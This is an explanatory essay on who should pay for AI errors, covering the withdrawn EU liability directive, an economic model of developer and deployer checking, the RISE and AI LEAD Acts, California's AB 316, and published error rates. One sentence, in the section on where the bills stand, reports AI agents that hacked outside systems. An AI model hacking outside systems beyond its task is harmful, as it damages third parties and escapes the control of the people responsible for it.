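Supporters of the withdrawal thought the directive would add little. National governments had shown little interest, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and some people questioned the need for the directive once the EU had decided to include software in its product liability rules. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that its consumer protection committee called the proposal "premature and unnecessary". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued that member states would have applied the rules differently (Euronews, 2025).

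Virkkunen's objection is a little odd, because national rules can differ even more without a common directive. The point about overlap is better, since someone with a physical injury can now sue the developer without proving fault.

Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). In a statement quoted by the law firm Wiggin, he accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty" and a "Wild West approach" that benefits only large technology companies. He had acknowledged the overlap in 2024 but thought the product liability rules left enough loopholes to justify a second law.

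American pressure may also have played a part. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to regulating AI, but adds that the proposal's prospects had not looked good before the summit either.

Voss was right that gaps remain, but the proposal would have only partly filled them. It would have helped claimants prove fault without making anyone liable in the absence of fault. Even with better access to evidence, the coat shop's customer would have been unlikely to go to court over £200. The proposal could have mattered more to a job applicant whom a chatbot falsely accused of embezzlement. National law may require her to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer will hold most of the evidence.

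## Proposals for dividing liability between developers and users

The withdrawn EU directive would mainly have helped people already harmed by an error. Liability rules can also prevent errors, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to reduce or catch them. But developers and deployers prevent errors in different ways, and a rule that puts the whole loss on one weakens the other's reason to prevent errors.

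### An economic model of who checks

De Chiara and colleagues analysed this problem in a University of Barcelona working paper in November 2025. The Toulouse School of Economics hosts a version dated March 2026 with the same title, authors, abstract and main results, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

In the model, an expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one. A surgeon, for example, could prescribe an established drug or operate. Operating benefits the surgeon, but if it goes badly, it harms the patient more than it benefits the surgeon. An AI system advises for or against the operation. Sometimes it hallucinates, and then its advice is no better than a coin toss. Before following the advice, the surgeon can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

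| | What it chooses | What it knows about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How much to invest in accuracy, and the price | The system's true accuracy |
| Expert (the deployer) | Whether to buy the system, whether to check its advice, and whether to take the risk | Only the baseline that the technology offers without extra investment |

If an expert who uses an AI system has to pay for any harm, she checks its output exactly when checking is worthwhile. She ignores a very inaccurate system, checks a moderately accurate one and follows a very accurate one without checking. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy. Customers can't see an improvement, so they won't pay more for it, and the developer doesn't pay for the harm.

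If the developer has to pay, it keeps improving the system until a little more accuracy costs as much as the harm it would prevent. Let *q* be the chance that the operation would go badly, *H* the harm, and *m* the share of hallucinations that a check catches. The developer's gain from each unit of accuracy is

$$\frac{qH}{2}\ \text{if the expert doesn't check,} \qquad \frac{(1-m)\,qH}{2}\ \text{if she does}$$

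(The 2 is there because a hallucinating system recommends the operation only half the time.) If checks catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer has only a fifth as much reason to improve. Better checking can therefore make the AI less accurate. The expert also tends to check too little and take too many risks, because somebody else pays for the harm and only her reputation holds her back.

The best liability rule depends on how accurate the technology already is. De Chiara and colleagues plot a case in which an operation goes badly 30% of the time, the harm is five times the benefit, and a cheap check catches 80% of hallucinations. Solving their formulas for this case shows that an expert who is liable for harm ignores the AI if it is right less than about 57% of the time. She checks its favourable advice if it is right between about 57% and 95% of the time, and follows that advice unchecked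 above 95%. Making the expert liable gives the better overall result until the baseline technology is right about 83% of the time, after which making the developer liable is better. Between 83% and 95%, developer liability loses the checks that a liable expert would have made, but the extra accuracy is worth more.

A compromise would be to hold the expert using the AI liable unless she checked its advice. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule leads to too much checking, some of it for show. If a court can verify that she checked but not what she found, an expert who cares little about her reputation may discover a hallucination and follow the advice anyway, because the developer will bear the loss once she has checked.

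Some of the assumptions are doubtful. The model has a single developer, whose only reason to improve accuracy is to avoid paying for harm. In practice, OpenAI's standard contract leaves most losses with its customers, yet AI models' scores on hard factual questions have risen steeply since 2025. Developers also compete, and independent testers publish results that customers can read.

The model also assumes that the expert weighs the value of each check correctly. Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed wrong advice on puzzles they could have checked, even when they earned money for right answers. Making deployers liable may therefore produce less checking than the model predicts. The model further assumes that whoever is liable can pay, and Graciela Dela Torre probably couldn't.

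### A worked example

Suppose each undetected error costs £100, and a deployer can check an answer for £4 and catch 80% of errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of £8 (0.10 × 0.80 × £100). The check pays for itself only if the deployer bears at least half the loss. A deployer that bears 40% would save only £3.20 per check, so it won't check.

If the developer releases a better model and only 4% of answers are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of £3.20. That is less than the check costs, so even a deployer that bears the full loss will stop checking. Checking saves money only when the error rate is above 5%.

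| Per 1,000 answers | Cost of checks | Errors that pass | Loss from errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, no checks | £0 | 100 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 10% wrong, all checked | £4,000 | 20 | £2,000 | £6,000 |
| 4% wrong, no checks | £0 | 40 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| 4% wrong, all checked | £4,000 | 8 | £800 | £4,800 |

The deployer is right to stop checking, because checking every answer would raise the total cost from £4,000 to £4,800. But twice as many errors now reach customers as when the deployer checked the answers of a worse model. The improvement saves money overall, but the customers who receive those errors share in the saving only if somebody compensates them.

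The best liability rule can change as the technology improves. In the example, at a 10% error rate, making the developer liable instead of the deployer would end checks that save £4,000 per 1,000 answers. At 4%, the deployer does not check answers anyway, and a liable developer would save £1 per answer for each percentage point it cut from the error rate.

Splitting the loss gives both parties a reason to act, but a weaker one than bearing the whole loss would. At the higher error rate, a deployer that bears 60% of the loss will still check outputs. Each error the developer prevents then saves the developer only £8, because the check would have caught the error 80% of the time and the deployer would have paid 60% of the loss when it didn't. The Architectural Defect Doctrine, proposed for legal AI, would split losses in a similar way by reducing what the vendor owes when the lawyer was also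 at fault.

De Chiara and colleagues leave flags out of their model, but flags can make checking worthwhile again. In the earlier example of an employee who checks a model's outputs, the flag marked 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. At a 4% error rate, it would mark 124 of 1,000 answers, of which 28 would be wrong. Checking a marked answer prevents an average loss of about £18, so even a deployer that bears only a quarter of the loss will check it. Checking the marked answers costs about £500, and 18 errors still go uncaught, which brings the total cost, including losses from those errors, to about £2,260. Compared with no checks, the flag saves about £1,740 per 1,000 answers.

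If the developer were liable for the whole loss, the deployer would have no financial reason to check the answers that the model flags as possibly wrong, so the flags would prevent no losses. If the deployer were liable instead, it would use the flags, but the developer would gain from building them only if customers could tell that they work and would pay for them.

### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

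Two bills in the US Senate would divide the loss in nearly opposite ways.

| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | June 2025, by Cynthia Lummis, a Republican | September 2025, by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican |
| Situations covered | A licensed professional uses AI to serve a client | Anyone uses an AI system |
| Developer's position | Immune if it makes certain disclosures | Liable under product liability rules |
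| Who would usually pay | The professional | The developer |
| Contract terms that limit liability | Not addressed | Mostly unenforceable |

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025, or RISE Act, would require a developer that wants immunity to publish two documents before release. A *model card* describes the system's training data, tests, performance, limitations and safeguards. A *model specification* contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate its answers. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear information about known limitations and types of failure.

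The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material type of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm that the delay caused. Immunity would never cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

Senator Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Professionals are among the people best able to check an answer, but responsible use doesn't prevent every mistake. If a careful radiologist and a scanning system both missed a tumour, the patient could lose her claim against the developer and have no good claim against the radiologist.

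In a case like *Farris*, the bill would change little for the lawyer, who already had to check the brief and lost his fee. It could protect Thomson Reuters from a claim by his client. That protection might be disputed, because a member of Steven Howe's staff generated the draft and the bill covers only use by a licensed professional. The bill wouldn't apply to Dela Torre, who had no licence, or to the coat shop.

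The economic model gives the bill some support. De Chiara and colleagues find that if everyone can see how accurate a system is, holding the expert liable leads both sides to make the best choices. The expert checks when she should, and the developer invests in accuracy because customers will pay for it.

The documents that the RISE Act calls for may not show much, however. A model card only has to be as rigorous as those of the developer's competitors, so developers could meet the standard with vague cards if the whole industry published them. The bill also doesn't require error rates for particular tasks, so a lawyer might learn that a system scored 90% on a legal benchmark but not how often it misquotes court decisions. The duty to disclose a new failure begins when the developer discovers it, which gives developers a reason not to look very hard.

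The bill would give a developer the same immunity whether its system flagged doubtful answers or the developer only described the system's weaknesses in a public document. It therefore wouldn't directly reward better flagging. Flagging could still help developers win customers, since professionals who are liable for every error they miss have good reason to prefer a system that points errors out.

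### The AI LEAD Act: treating AI as a product

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is strict liability. The bill counts financial and reputational losses as harm, while the EU's product liability rules mostly exclude them. A solar company could therefore sue over lost customers, or a job applicant over lost salary, but they would still have to prove one of the four grounds.

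It is less clear whether the solar company could sue. The bill's headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", but its section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals.

The rules on defective design could encourage developers to improve their flags. A claimant would normally have to show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. A rival chatbot that marks doubtful answers at little extra cost would be good evidence of such a design. Once one developer had shown that flags work, others would risk liability by leaving them out. Mark Walters lacked this kind of evidence in his Georgia lawsuit.

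By contrast, the bill's warning rules could limit a developer's liability, because a developer wouldn't have to warn about a risk that is "open and obvious" to an ordinary user. Most adults have heard that chatbots make mistakes, so a developer could argue that even a general warning was unnecessary. A claimant could reply that the danger is a particular wrong answer that looks just like a correct one, which isn't obvious. The bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18.

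Deployers would face much less liability under the bill. A business that uses AI as the developer intended would not be liable merely for using it. It would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer was part of the case and able to pay.

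This fits a deployer that could not have found the error, but it poorly fits the coat shop, which is better placed than the developer to catch a wrong refund deadline. If the shop loads last year's policy by mistake, the developer has arguably done nothing wrong. The customer would then have to bring a claim against the shop under state law, which the bill would leave in place unless it conflicted with the new rules. For many other errors, the developer would pay, and the shop would have less reason to check than it has now.

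The bill would also bar developers and deployers from using their terms to waive people's rights, rule out a court or other procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. OpenAI's cap on damages would be hard to defend against a claim for serious injury, and its arbitration clause would probably be unenforceable for claims under the bill. It is less certain that the ban would cover the indemnities that OpenAI requires from business customers. If it did not, a developer could pay the victim and then recover the money from the deployer.

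In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin argues that letting victims sue would force companies to design their products with safety in mind. Economists make the same argument for developer liability. It is most persuasive where deployers and users would have caught few errors anyway.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have left committee. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows no action after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, and the AIP's page on the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists only its introduction. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, included one enacted AI law, which concerns sexual images published without consent. Both Senate bills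 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first.

Developer liability may get more attention in the next Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing legislation on company liability. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (October 2026) describes a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

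Hawley has also announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he proposed it in response to AI agents that had hacked outside systems. Recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness, so the bill would do little about ordinary wrong answers. At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, though he thought existing state law was flexible enough to apply to AI.

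### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has already passed a much narrower rule. Since 1 January 2026, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants there from using the AI's autonomy as a defense.

The bill passed the state Assembly by 70 votes to 1. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for state senators, used Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt* to illustrate the defence that the bill bars. It acknowledged that there were no examples of a defendant winning with this defence, so the law rules out an argument that was already failing. The law could matter more as businesses let AI agents do more without human approval.

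The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this by explicitly preserving other defences, including evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

In a lawsuit over the coat, the shop could still blame the developer for a faulty model, the developer could blame the shop for an outdated policy file, and either could argue that the customer should have checked the returns page. Neither could defend itself just by saying that the chatbot acted on its own. But if both had taken reasonable care, a customer suing for negligence would still get no compensation.

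AB 316 therefore leaves checking to whoever already had a duty to do it, and makes the careless party pay. It gives developers a reason to build in error flags only if a court decides that a careful developer would have included them. The Senate analysis also warned that state and local agencies that use AI might face more claims and higher insurance costs, which could lead them to check outputs more or use AI less.

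### Publishing error rates by task

Disclosure could change without a new law. Developers or independent testers could publish how often each product is wrong on particular tasks, and deployers could refuse to buy products without these error rates. In the economic model, the main objection to making the expert pay is that she can't see how accurate the system is, and published error rates would weaken that objection.

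Developers would have to report error rates for each task because an average can hide large differences. Suppose a shop's chatbot is wrong about opening hours 1% of the time and about exceptions to the refund policy 15% of the time. If the developer reports only an average of 4%, the shop can't tell which answers need a human. With both figures, it can let the chatbot handle opening hours and send questions about refund exceptions to an employee.

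An error rate alone also doesn't reflect how well a system flags its errors. In the worked example, a chatbot with a 3% error rate and no flags would cost a liable deployer £3,000 per 1,000 answers. The chatbot with a 4% error rate and the flag would cost about £2,260, but it would rank second on accuracy. Each published result should therefore include the share of answers that are wrong, the share of wrong answers that the system flags, and the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. A developer that improved its flags could then show customers the improvement.

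These numbers take some effort to measure well. A test of 1,000 questions often can't distinguish a 3% error rate from a 4% one, so testers would have to publish the number of questions too. They would also have to name the model version, test several wordings of each question, and keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. And they would need to include the products that matter most, which Vals AI's test of legal research tools did not.

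Companies could also share incident logs, which would help deployers decide what to test for. But like Damien Charlotin's database of false citations, these logs can't show how often errors occur. Published error rates would help deployers decide which product to buy and what to check.

No published error rate covers an individual shop's refund policy, so deployers would still have to run their own tests. Publishing error rates would also leave open who pays for errors. It would work best where deployers already bear the loss, because they have the most reason to read the figures.

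### Promising to pay for unflagged errors

A developer could promise to pay if its figures prove wrong. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement, since the company will have to pay if it fails.

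A similar promise could cover factual errors that the system didn't flag. In the worked example at a 4% error rate, a developer without flags would owe £4,000 per 1,000 answers. With flags, it would owe £1,200 for the 12 unflagged wrong answers. The deployer would bear the loss from flagged errors, so it would have a reason to check flagged answers.

A developer could cheat by flagging every answer, which would turn the flag into a general warning. The contract could prevent this by making the developer pay £4 for each flagged answer that was correct, to cover the wasted check. The developer would then owe about £1,580 with the honest flag and £3,840 if it flagged everything. But someone would have to establish which answers were wrong, and on small claims this might cost more than the promise was worth. The contract would suit tasks with a clear right answer, such as quoting a court decision,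 better than open-ended advice.

An insurer could offer the same protection and charge more for products that often made unflagged errors. This could be more realistic for a small shop than negotiating with a developer, and it would give the insurer a reason to collect error rates. But both arrangements pay only the deployer, and only after it suffers a loss. A job applicant whom a chatbot falsely accuses of embezzlement would have no claim under either, because she has no contract with the developer, deployer or insurer and never sees the flag.
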